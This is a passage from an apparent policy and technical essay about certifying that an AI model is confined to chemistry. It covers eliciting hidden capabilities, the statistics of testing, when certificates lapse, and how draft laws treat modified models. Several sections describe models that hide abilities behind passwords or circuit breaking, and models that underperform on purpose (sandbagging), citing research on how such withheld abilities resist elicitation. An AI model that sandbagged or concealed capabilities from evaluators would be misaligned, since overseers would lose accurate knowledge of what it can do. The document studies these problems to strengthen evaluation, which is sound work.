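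Fine-tuning on good examples worked well when the answers were long. One example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on writing programs and solving mathematics problems, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise than a single letter.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When given examples written by a weaker model, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its own best, even with many examples. This is a problem for a certifier whose experts are less able than the model they are testing.

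When the team had no good examples and could only mark answers right or wrong, the result depended on how well the model performed at the start. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the model's ability in programming and in explaining faults in code if the weak model it had learned to imitate was good enough. In mathematics the weak model almost never got a problem right, so there was little to reward and the training worked much less well. For some subjects, then, the certifier needs good worked answers before it can conclude much from a failed attempt at reinforcement learning.

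Training on one subject often unlocked others. A model with both programming and mathematics locked recovered both after training on only one, and this often held even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little. The chemistry model's chemistry was never hidden, so training it further on chemistry would be a poor way to look for its programming ability. Training it on programming examples, though, might reveal much of its ability in law.

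These locked models may be easier to unlock than some others. In a small experiment with artificial tasks, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their strong models to be good at the hidden tasks first, which may have made the abilities easier to find. They did not try to simulate a company that deliberately makes its model resist fine-tuning. A model might also underperform on purpose, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that an ability withheld this way may be harder to bring out than one locked behind a password.

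*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) added a second kind of test model, in which the developers hide the ability through *circuit breaking*, training that disrupts a model's internal activations. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reuses both kinds in work on a method that changes the model's internal calculation. An attention head is a small component of a transformer that moves information between parts of the text. In the main experiment, the researchers told four models either to answer 400 multiple-choice questions correctly or to get them wrong, and recorded which heads' activity varied together. Heads that worked as a group when the model answered correctly were less closely connected when it answered wrongly.

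They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. In all sixteen combinations of model and grouping method, this recovered more of the suppressed accuracy, on average, than switching off the same number of heads at random. Accuracy under honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points. The size of the gain varied by model. The method needs recordings of the same model both trying and not trying, which a certifier can produce when an instruction causes the poor performance. If fine-tuning causes it, the certifier would first need to find a way to make the model try, and that is most of the certifier's task.

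A certifier could turn these experiments into an examination for its own team. It would take a general model, lock the programming behind a password and hand it over without saying which subject it had locked. It could also include some models that never had the ability, so that a team can't do well by reporting a hidden ability every time. The share of the hidden ability that the team recovers is

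(team's score − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a password-locked model scores 5 per cent without the password and 60 per cent with it, and the team raises its score to 49 per cent without the password, the team has recovered 44 of the 55 points, or 80 per cent. A team that recovers only 30 per cent should not certify systems.

### A margin for methods nobody has yet

The team can use only the methods that exist when it does the work. To allow for later ones, the certifier needs some idea of how much new methods usually add, in a unit that works across different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the compute-equivalent gain for this. Take a model trained with C FLOP, apply the improvement and note the new score. Then estimate C′, the amount of training that an unimproved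 model of the same family would need to reach that score. The gain is

CEG = C′ / C.

One of their cases concerns a checker, a model that rates many candidate solutions to a mathematics problem so that the system can submit the best one. Researchers at OpenAI trained such a checker on whether each step of a solution was correct, instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by 8 points. With the old kind of checker, a larger model trained with about 200 times as much computing had scored 20 points higher. If scores rise by the same amount each time computing is multiplied by ten, the improvement was equivalent to training with 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much computing.

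The same relation can be turned round to give a margin. If each tenfold increase in training computation adds g points to the score, then

margin = g × log₁₀(CEG).

Suppose the competitor has added general English text to its chemistry model's training. The certifier's team spends the whole budget on the model and raises its programming score to 28 per cent. The level L is 40 per cent, and general models gain 10 points on this test for each tenfold increase in training. These figures are invented, but the gains in the table come from Davidson and colleagues.

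| Later improvement as large as | CEG | Margin | 28 plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better ways of choosing among many candidate programs | about 6 | 7.8 points | 35.8 |
| A checker trained on each step | about 8 | 9.0 points | 37.0 |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 10.0 points | 38.0 |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 | more than 13.0 points | more than 41.0 |
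| Solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 | more than 14.1 points | more than 42.1 |

The certifier's team would already have used tools and solved examples, so allowing for them again would count them twice. The checker trained on each step is a better guide, because it improved on a method that was already good. Adding an improvement of that size brings the model to 37 per cent, and it passes. Adding two brings it to 46, if their effects add up, and it fails. The certifier therefore has to decide how many improvements to expect during the life of the certificate, and can't work that out from the historical figures. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. Here, allowing for one improvement means refusing any model that scores 31 per cent or more.

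The method can also produce unreasonably large margins. When Davidson and colleagues applied their formula to a model fine-tuned on mathematical papers, they estimated a CEG of 1,700 on the MATH problems, and 1.2 million when the model also took the most common of many answers. They regard some of these estimates as implausibly high. A CEG of 1.2 million would give a margin of 61 points here, which hardly any model could clear. Davidson and colleagues calculated their figures from other researchers' published results and don't have high confidence in any single one, but they consider the overall picture more reliable. Most of the improvements they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

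The definition of g assumes that the extra computing goes into more training on the same kind of data. For a model trained only on chemical compounds, ten times as much of that training would add almost nothing to its programming score, so g would be close to zero and the formula would give almost no margin. That margin would be too small, because the methods the certifier is worried about might use programming data. The example therefore takes g from general models.

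CEG also measures how much elicitation weakens a limit on training. If an improvement has a CEG of 8 for some task, a model with that improvement trained at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP performs the task about as well as an unimproved model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

If newer models already show nearly everything they can do, certifiers could use smaller margins. The gpt-oss test gives some evidence that they do. OpenAI had trained the model extensively with reinforcement learning before the test, and Wallace and colleagues did not expect large changes in its general abilities. They found almost no change in cybersecurity. Khan's finding that an elaborate prompt no longer helped GPT-5 is further evidence. Developers have a strong commercial reason to train useful habits into their models, and each habit they train in leaves less for others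 to add.

However, changing the harness still greatly raised the ARC-AGI-3 score of GPT-6 Astra, a recent model. Davidson and colleagues note that many improvements work only once a model is large enough, so each new generation may gain less from older improvements and begin to benefit from others. They also found that improvements often build on one another.

These results are hard to compare because each gap depends on its baseline. Wei and colleagues started with a fairly basic agent and one attempt, while Wallace and colleagues started with a model that OpenAI had already worked on for months. The evidence suggests that better prompts now add little in subjects where developers train their models hard, and that scaffolds can still add a great deal on long tasks. It doesn't support a general claim that the gap is closing. The trend matters less for the first chemistry company, because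 the company created its own gap by training a general model to decline everything but chemistry.

### Lower bounds and greater access

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart objected in 2024 that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on what a model can do. A success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure may mean only that the team missed the right method. Greenblatt and colleagues concede that their definition of having an ability has the same limitation, since an untried prompt might always do better. Even competent evaluators miss things. For example, ARC Prize used a harness that limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance.

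The usual reply is that the certifier only needs to know what a later user could make the model do, and that it can have more access than any later user. A law could require the company to hand over the weights, the training data and a version of the model from before the refusal training, and to have the engineers who built it help the certifier. The certifier could also spend ten times the budget B. If a skilled team with all of this fails to get the model to write code, a customer with less money and less information will probably fail too. Wallace and colleagues used this reasoning when they tested gpt-oss with OpenAI's own training methods, which outsiders did not have.

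The reply works well for a model that stays on the company's servers, because customers can only send it questions, and the certifier can do that and much more. It is weaker against the company itself, which may know things it has not told the certifier, such as the secret key to a hidden general model. It is also weaker when the model is better at the task than anyone who could write examples for it, because experiments with locked models show that weak examples can leave much of an ability hidden. A certifier who can check answers automatically may overcome this with reinforcement learning, but only if the model sometimes succeeds.

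For published weights, the certifier's advantage is temporary, because thousands of people may work on them in the following years with newer methods. The certifier can respond with a larger budget and a wider margin, or it can decline to certify published weights whose conversion would do serious harm.

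## What a limited number of tests can show about untested domains

Even if the certifier's team closed the elicitation gap on every task it tested, the coverage gap would remain, because the certificate also covers tasks the team did not test.

A long list of tests can make the untested area look smaller than it is. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument from evidence, that one of its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or pursuing hidden aims against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, covered far less than their number suggested.

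### No successes in n tests

Let p be the share of tasks outside chemistry on which the model would reach L, and suppose the certifier draws n of those tasks at random and independently. The chance that the model fails them all is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5 per cent or more satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

The bound of 3/n is the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the true success rate were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the formula when some were claiming operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has lost none of 300 patients can rule out a death rate above about 1 per cent, but not one of half a per cent.

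A system that fails all 300 of 300 tests could still succeed on up to 1 per cent of tasks. If the certifier has a list of 20,000 tasks outside chemistry, that is 200 tasks, though the system is certified as unable to do any task on the list. Lowering the limit to one task in 20,000 would take 60,000 random tests, so the certifier would do better to test all 20,000 tasks.

A certifier who wants a separate limit for each subject needs more tests. With 100 subjects and a 5 per cent risk of error in each, about five of the limits would be wrong on average if every true rate lay just above its limit. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by 100, which raises the limit from 3/n to 7.6/n. Ruling out a 1 per cent rate in every subject then takes about 760 clean tests per subject, or 76,000 in all. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability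 is Absent?*, give such corrections for dangerous capabilities. They also describe a test that checks the evidence as it arrives and needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. Applying their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of an absent capability rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

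### No list to draw from

The 3/n limit depends on independent tests. Suppose the 300 tasks come from 12 subjects, with 25 tasks each. A model that can do one programming task can probably do others, so 25 failures in programming tell the certifier much less than 25 failures in unrelated subjects. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the correction to safety tests, with the warning that it is only approximate. With ρ at 0.1, the 300 tasks are worth about 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1 to 3.4 per cent. If each subject stands or falls as a whole, ρ is 1, the 300 tasks are worth 12, and the exact formula gives a limit of 22 per cent.

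Random sampling is harder to arrange than independence. A pollster can draw names from an electoral register, but there is no comparable list of tasks outside chemistry. A certifier could use a catalogue of the tasks people do at work, but it would leave out anything that nobody does for a living, such as coordinating a thousand copies of oneself. The share p would also be very different for the same model depending on whether the catalogue listed programming as one task or as ten thousand.

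European regulators faced this problem when they had to decide which models count as general. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission concluded that a precise list of the necessary capabilities and tasks was "not feasible". It instead treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions both above and below the threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can competently do. The chemistry company would rely on that exception, so it would still need a way to show that its model can do nothing else.

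A certifier who samples from a convenient set of tasks learns about that set. Kaur points out that a clean result on one collection puts no limit on successes in another unless something connects the two, because those successes could all lie in tasks that the first collection rarely includes. In Kaur's comparison, the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real questions from users. Those questions came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attackers' prompts.

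In the preprint *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) calculates the worst-case error in reconstructing a system's behaviour when a tester can assume no connection between tasks. In the simplest case, with two possible answers to each task, this error is half the share of the workload that the tests did not cover. If the tested tasks make up 90 per cent of what customers ask, the error is at most 5 per cent. If no request ever repeats, the worst-case error stays at 50 per cent, the same as with no testing, however many tasks the tester tries.

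### When finite tests are enough

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) analyzes what kind of connection between tested and untested domains would let a limited number of tests support claims about the untested ones. The results are positive for claims about averages and mostly negative for claims about every task.

For averages, the tester wants a model's mean score in each of m environments, to within an error ε. An environment is a known probability distribution over questions, such as the mixture found in one subject. If the environments have no questions in common, the tester can do little better than test each one separately, so the work grows in proportion to m. If they overlap, the tester can draw every question from a single pool and reweight the answers for each environment. The number of tests needed then grows in proportion to

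(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong result. V measures how badly the best possible pool fits the environment that it fits worst. If p_i(z) is the probability of question z in environment i, and q(z) is its probability in the pool,

V = the smallest value, over all pools q, of the largest value, over all i, of Σ (p_i(z) − q(z))² / q(z).

V is 0 when all m environments are identical and m − 1 when no two share a question. If each of 1,000 subjects uses half of a common stock of questions, V is at most 1. Ignoring constant factors, pooled testing then takes about 1/500 as many tests as testing each subject separately. Questions in law, tax and insurance might well overlap.

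This helps a certifier less than it seems to, because the method requires a description of every environment in advance, and a subject nobody thought of adds no questions to the pool. An average is also the wrong measure, since a model that scores 1 per cent in logistics may solve one in a hundred logistics problems every time it tries them.

For claims about every task, Wu and colleagues count the inputs on which a model gives a wrong answer. The counting works the same way if the marked inputs are successes outside chemistry, and the narrowness certificate then claims that the count is zero. Their proof compares two models. One has no marked inputs among the 2^n possible ones, and the other has a block of 2M + 1 neighbouring marked inputs at a random place. A tester who tries T inputs hits the block with a probability of at most

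T × (2M + 1) / 2^n.

Suppose one model fails on every input and another succeeds on only 2M + 1 inputs, chosen at random. If the tests have at most a one-in-four chance of including any of those inputs, the tester usually sees only failures from both models, so no method can reliably estimate to within M how many inputs a model succeeds on. With 2^40 inputs (about 1.1 trillion) and M equal to 500, even 270 million tests are too few.

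Restricting the size of the model does not help, because even a very small model can check whether a number lies between two others. The result holds even if the tester makes more queries than it would take to write out the whole model. Wu and colleagues proved it for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical switches. They expect it to hold for transformers too but have not shown this.

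The proof allows for the worst possible model, but a finite number of tests can be enough if the tester knows that the model belongs to a better-behaved class. The paper's example is a parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s in certain fixed positions of the input is odd. Every parity function answers 1 on exactly half of all inputs, except the one that always answers 0. The chance that ten random tests of any other parity function all return 0 is therefore 1 in 1,024. Similarly, if chemistry models were always either confined to chemistry or broadly capable, a few dozen tests would show which kind a given model was.

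Nobody has shown that a system's abilities in tested and untested domains are connected. When Greenblatt and colleagues restored models' hidden abilities in one subject, abilities in other subjects often returned too. This is some evidence of a connection, but the models were already general, and the abilities had all been hidden in the same way. Wu and colleagues recommend that certifiers state what they assume about the family of tasks. A certificate of narrowness would therefore include the supposed connection between domains, so that others can challenge it.

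### How large an evaluation must be

Kaur turns the argument about clean results into a formula for planning a test. It concerns red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model. Suppose an unacceptable model gives harmful answers to a share p of prompts and an acceptable one to a smaller share r × p. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n. To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the tester needs

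n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p × (1 − r)).

The value of τ depends on how much worse it is to release a bad model than to delay a good one. A regulator who considers it a hundred times worse, and who starts with even odds, needs τ to be 0.01. With r at one half, the formula gives these sizes:

| Harm rate of an unacceptable model | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 914 |
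| 1 in 1,000 | 9,203 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,096 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 921,000 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a tenfold reduction in the odds takes 457 prompts, so AdvBench is big enough. At 1 in 100,000, it would need to be almost 1,800 times larger to meet the regulator's standard. Kaur puts the shortfall for rare harms at three orders of magnitude. These harm rates are assumptions, since developers publish few measurements, but the exact values have little effect on the conclusion that current suites are large enough for common harms and too small for very rare ones.

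The same arithmetic applies to narrowness if p is the share of tasks outside chemistry on which the model succeeds and the certifier can draw tasks at random. It suits the certificate's purpose less well, because a company might accept one harmful answer in 100,000 but the certificate allows no success at all. Kaur treats whether a model can produce an output under any procedure as a separate question, and a claim of narrowness depends on the answer. One reproduced success is strong evidence that the model can, while finding none hardly changes the odds, however large n is.

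Kaur's treatment of skilled testers is more useful to a certifier. Let q₁ be the chance that a team finds an ability that is there, and q₀ the chance that it reports one that isn't. A failed search multiplies the odds that the ability exists by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀). With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, the odds fall to a ninth, the same reduction as about 4,400 fixed prompts give at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The certifier can estimate q₁ with password-locked models. A team that adapts each question to the last answer has run only one trial, however many questions it asks. The calculation also covers only the ability the team was looking for.

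### Testing skills that many tasks share

A certifier who can't sample every subject might test the skills that most subjects need, such as planning, programming and learning from instructions. If a model can't plan, the certifier can infer without a logistics test that it would probably fail at logistics.

There is some evidence that this kind of prediction works. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* describes a method that uses 18 scales to rate how much each question demands of various abilities. The researchers used results from 63 tasks to build ability profiles for 15 language models, and the profiles predicted how the models would do on new questions. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using the same rating procedure to combine scores in four cognitive domains into one measure of generality under the EU's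 AI Act.

Learning from instructions is perhaps the most informative skill to test. The certifier can invent a board game or a system of notation, explain it in the prompt and see whether the model can use it. Because the material is new, the training data can't have contained the answer, and a model that does well can probably use explanations of other subjects too. The filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments were able to use facts missing from their training data when the researchers put those facts in the prompt.

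The chemists need the model to have some of these skills, so choosing the level L is difficult here too. A model that can propose an eight-step synthesis is planning, unless it has memorised the route, so a strict test of planning would reject the model.

A low score can also mislead, because a model can be poor at planning and still remember a great deal of law. The 15 models in the *General scales* study were all language models, whose abilities grew together from similar text. A model trained mainly on chemical compounds may not fit that pattern, just as a chess program can plan many moves ahead but do nothing else. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) makes the more basic objection that generality is breadth of performance across tasks and does not come from an underlying intelligence. If that is right, breadth has to be measured directly. High scores on shared skills are still a good reason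 to refuse a certificate, but low scores are a much weaker reason to grant one.

### Searching instead of sampling

A certifier can also search for successes deliberately. It might ask a strong AI model to propose subjects, test the chemistry model on a few tasks in each, and test further wherever the chemistry model gets partway. This method suits a claim that the model fails every task outside chemistry, because one success refutes the claim. It also uses partial answers as clues about where to test next, which random sampling would ignore.

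If the search finds nothing, though, the certifier can't calculate an equivalent of the 3/n limit, because the tasks were neither random nor independent. Testing the search on password-locked models would give some idea of how good it is, but the people who lock them can only choose subjects they think of, so the result would be little evidence about subjects nobody thinks of.

Searching also fails when there are no partial successes to guide it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that behave differently on inputs that testers rarely meet. If testers can expect to meet only about one such input, choosing each question in light of earlier answers does not remove the worst-case error. The secret-signature construction by Goldwasser and colleagues is an extreme case. *Fundamental Limits* also proves that testers can overcome this barrier if they can examine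 a model's internal activity. A certifier has that access but would need to know which internal signal to look for, and no signal is known for "any ability outside chemistry".

A certifier with a limited budget must choose between breadth and depth. With $1 million, a certifier could spend $100,000 on each of ten subjects, which leaves many subjects untested, or $1,000 on each of a thousand, which may miss latent abilities. However, training the model not to refuse helps in every subject at once, so a certifier who did this first could detect abilities hidden only by refusals much more cheaply. A quick pass over a thousand subjects could then show where to spend the rest of the money, although it would still miss abilities that need better scaffolds or further training to appear.

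## When a certificate should lapse

Suppose the chemistry model passes. The certificate records the scaffold, the level L, a budget of $300 and a fingerprint of the weights. Two years later the fingerprint still matches, but the certificate may no longer be true, because $300 now buys more modification than it did at the time of the test.

### How a fixed budget comes to buy more

People find ways to get more out of the same weights over time. Companies publish better harness settings, as OpenAI did for ARC-AGI-3, and researchers publish training data, as Shen and colleagues did. Stronger general models can also write scaffolds for weaker ones and produce solved examples to train them on.

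The outside models have lately improved faster. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that models from the developer Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed this mostly to the company's use of AI in its own research. Nobody seems to have measured how fast the cost of converting a narrow model falls, but the estimate is a reason to expect it to fall quickly.

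A certifier can still work out what a given rate would imply. Let P₀ be the cost, on the day of the test, of the cheapest known way to bring the model to L on some task outside chemistry. If that cost halves every T months, it reaches the budget B after

T × log₂(P₀ / B) months.

If the team spent $5,000 getting the chemistry model to write programs, the budget is $300 and the cost halves every six months, the certificate lasts about two years. If the cost halves every three months, it lasts about one year. The certificate's duration depends on the logarithm of the ratio of cost to budget, so a model that cost ten times as much to convert would gain only another 20 months at the slower rate.

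Actual costs also fall in jumps, for example when someone releases a new harness, so the formula gives at best an upper limit on how long to wait before testing again.

A budget in bytes doesn't become outdated in this way, because the length of the shortest program that makes the model general stays the same. If somebody finds a 500-byte prompt that makes the model general, a certificate with a limit of 1,000 bytes was false from the start, and it lapses because the evidence for it no longer holds.

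A certificate can also stay true and become useless, once anyone can download a general model that beats L.

### Hosted models and released weights

As long as the chemistry model runs only on the company's servers, the company can log every request and knows which weights and which filter handled it. It can't see the software on a customer's computer, but a hundred attempts at the same programming exercise would show up in the log. If the company fine-tunes the model on a customer's compounds, it can test each adapter before switching it on.

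The certifier can therefore issue a certificate that holds only while the company runs these weights behind this filter and reports changes, and can withdraw it when methods improve. Withdrawal is effective because one operator can switch the model off. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department Sanders and Casar want to create could order dangerous systems taken off the internet, modified or disabled.

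The promise depends on the company's honesty and its security. The certifier needs its own access to the logs because the company loses money if it reports a problem. If somebody steals the weights, the conditions no longer hold, and the certifier has to treat the model as released.

Once the company publishes the weights, nobody can log what people do with them or recall the copies. A lapsed certificate could stop companies from hosting or selling the model, but anyone with a copy could keep using it. The certifier can promise only that a team with stated methods and a stated budget failed to convert the model on a certain date. It can also forecast how long such attempts will keep failing.

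The forecast has to cover the whole period in which people might use the copies. If the cost of conversion halves every six months, a hosted model that the certifier retests every year must initially cost at least four times the budget to convert, or $1,200. For released weights that people will use for five years, the cost halves ten times, so it must start at 1,024 times the budget or more, about $307,000. A certifier could reasonably certify a model for hosting and refuse to certify the same weights for release.

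Release has advantages not included in this calculation. A hospital can keep using the model if the company fails, and outside researchers can look for hidden abilities and publish what they find. The certifier then learns of a mistake sooner but can do much less about it.

### What "easily modified" would mean

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, took later changes to a model into account. It defined a class of powerful models by whether a model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control. A model counted even if its maker sold it with safeguards meant to block the dangerous use.

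The last provision would have suited a certifier, because it ignored filters and refusals. The chemistry company could not have escaped the definition by pointing out that its product declines such requests. But the definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of weights that were trained on broad data. It also concerned only a few dangerous tasks, so ordinary skill in programming or law would not have counted, and the order did not say how to measure ease.

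The summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act by Sanders and Casar uses similar wording for general ability. It defines a system as superintelligent if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The sponsors' press release of 23 September 2026, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a stricter test, in which the system "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", and does not mention modification. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* does not mention modification either.

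The two descriptions lead to different results for a latent capability. Under the press release's test, a general model hidden behind a chemistry filter becomes illegal only when someone brings out its other abilities, while under the summary's test it could be illegal from the day the company finishes training it. The summary's threshold is also lower, since a model only has to match people.

Whether a modification is easy depends on who does it and when. Anyone can easily use a 600-byte prompt that reveals programming ability once somebody has written it. Shen and colleagues' cheapest training run cost $75, but it needed the right data. A company might find it easy to pay $52,000 for recordings like those that taught talkie to program, but most individuals would not.

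A court could read "easily" as meaning easy to carry out or easy to discover, and the two can differ greatly in difficulty. It would also have to choose the date at which to judge how easy the change was. If it chose the date of the trial, a change that was hard when the company sold the model may have become easy by then.

That would be harsh under this bill, which, according to Reason, bans possessing as well as developing certain dangerous systems and applies criminal penalties to people who are reckless. If the "easily modified" test applied to possession too, a hospital could break the law because a stranger had published a set of training examples. Legislators could avoid this by replacing "easily" with a stated budget of money, computing, data and skill, and by protecting anyone who relies on a current certificate.

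### Rules about particular abilities

The Sanders and Casar bill also bans systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason magazine quotes the first, the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and argues that, by the sponsors' own account, today's leading models already have it. According to Roll Call, the traits also include the ability to modify the system's own functions, to deceive humans and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

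The last of these could apply to the chemistry model even if nobody modifies it. A model that understands reactions well enough to be worth buying may give some help with a chemical weapon, even if it can do nothing outside chemistry. A certificate of narrowness would not rule this out, because the ability lies inside the permitted domain, so the certifier would have to test for it separately.

If an owner fine-tunes the chemistry model until it can hack into computers, the modified system has a listed trait, however little computing the training took. The precursor rule therefore catches such changes better than a limit on computing does. But because the rule covers traits that a system displays, it applies only after the change, so the company can't use it beforehand to judge whether the unmodified weights are safe to sell.

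Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the House and Senate versions of the bill were both in committee after the November 2026 elections. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, limited to AI that designs and builds better AI. That bill might drop both the general definition and the wording about modification.

In September 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills introduced in this way very rarely become law.

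ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that "can cause serious damage" to national security because it is able to overcome the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition has no "easily modified" clause. A court might read "can" broadly enough to cover what a system could do after a small change, but the definition doesn't require that reading.

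The draft deals with modification elsewhere, in its rules on four "precursor skills": cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquiring financial resources and developing high-risk technology. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions for AI developers, including filtering training data and measures to stop fine-tuning from strengthening those skills. The precautions would also cover abilities that are harmless in themselves but likely to produce "transferable gains" in a listed skill.

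Programming is probably such an ability, since a model that can repair software has much of what it needs to attack it. A customer who spent $300 teaching the chemistry model to program might therefore break the rules. Any amount of computing counts, however small, which is what a certifier would want. The weak point is the word "material", because an improvement is material if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase in the skill, and experts could disagree about a model that goes from 4 to 20 per cent.

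The uncertainty is serious because ControlAI's draft sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for helping to develop superintelligence, and it counts work designed to produce a material improvement in a listed skill as such help. The wording could cover a university group that fine-tuned a small model to find security holes, or an evaluation team trying to find out what a model can do.

### Rules that count computing

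Limits on training computation are easier to apply. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires neither below 10^22. The sister text from If Anyone Builds It defines post-training, including fine-tuning, as a training run that follows the first one. So a customer's fine-tuning seems to count as a separate run whose total excludes the FLOP used to train the original weights.

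At $2 an hour, a customer could buy about $5,600 worth of H100 time at peak speed before reaching 10^22 FLOP. The s1 run used about a four-hundredth of that compute, and fine-tuning talkie used about a hundredth. Almost every gain from further training described in the earlier sections would have needed no approval. The limit doesn't cover better prompts, whatever capabilities they reveal, because prompting is not training.

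The treaty's limits on hardware have the same gap. The sister text defines a covered cluster, a group of AI chips large enough for special rules, as one with more computing power than 16 H100s. The s1 researchers used exactly 16. At peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. A note to the text describes the limit as probably safe "for some time yet" and leaves later changes to the treaty's technical body. Scher and colleagues likewise expect a model trained at the upper threshold to be more capable, perhaps much more so, by the time a treaty takes effect, so a FLOP threshold becomes outdated for the same reasons as a certificate.

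The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models cover when someone who modifies a model takes on its provider's legal duties, not when a certificate should lapse. The modification must significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That principle would suit a certifier, but the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the chemistry model's base took 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 13,000 times the computing used in the s1 run. A customer could turn the chemistry model into a general assistant with far less.

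The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley, would require developers of advanced systems to submit them for government testing. Anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system counts as a developer, but none of the bill's 15 definitions covers "substantially". According to the legislative summary site Congress Docket, an advanced system is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Whether the chemistry model had been substantially modified would therefore matter only if it started from an extremely large base model.

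The table applies these rules to a case in which a customer raises the chemistry model's programming score from 4 to 50 per cent, either with a better prompt or with $300 of fine-tuning.

| Rule | Better prompt | $300 of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, revoked | Counts only if the model could then do one of the dangerous tasks | Same |
| Sanders and Casar, summary | Counts if such changes are "easy" and bring the model level with people across a broad range of tasks | Same |
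| Sanders and Casar, press release | Counts only once the model exceeds people across most domains | Same |
| Sanders and Casar, precursor traits | Counts if the result shows a listed trait, such as hacking | Same |
| ControlAI's draft | Unclear; may count if it materially improves a listed skill | Probably counts if the gain carries over to cyberattack |
| Scher and colleagues | Not training | Training, but far below 10^22 FLOP |
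| European Commission guidelines | No computing used for training | Far below a third of the original |
| Hawley's bill | Probably not a substantial modification | Counts only above 10^26 operations, and if "substantial" |

Rules based on the amount of computing give clear answers but miss both changes. Rules based on ability can catch them, but a developer can't easily tell in advance which side of the line a model falls on. A certificate with a stated budget could supply the missing number if the law also requires someone to rerun the test.

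### What should trigger a new test

Any change to the weights, including attaching an adapter, should suspend a certificate unless the certifier has agreed to that kind of change. Moving the model to a scaffold outside the certificate's terms should also suspend the certificate, for instance if the company removes the filter or connects the model to a search engine. Theft or release of the weights should end a hosted certificate at once.

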